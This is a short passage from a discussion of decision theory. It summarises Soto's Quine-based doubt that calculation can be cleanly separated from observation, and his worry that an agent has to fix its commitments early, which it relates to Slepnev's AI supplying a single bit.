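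Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that anyone can sharply separate calculation from observation. The commenter didn't see the difficulty, since an agent can treat whatever it works out internally as calculation. That seems workable for a digit the agent computes itself, but less clearly so for one it reads off someone else's computer. Soto also objected that the agent has to choose its commitment before it has thought much, so it may choose badly. Slepnev's AI is in the same position when it supplies its one bit.
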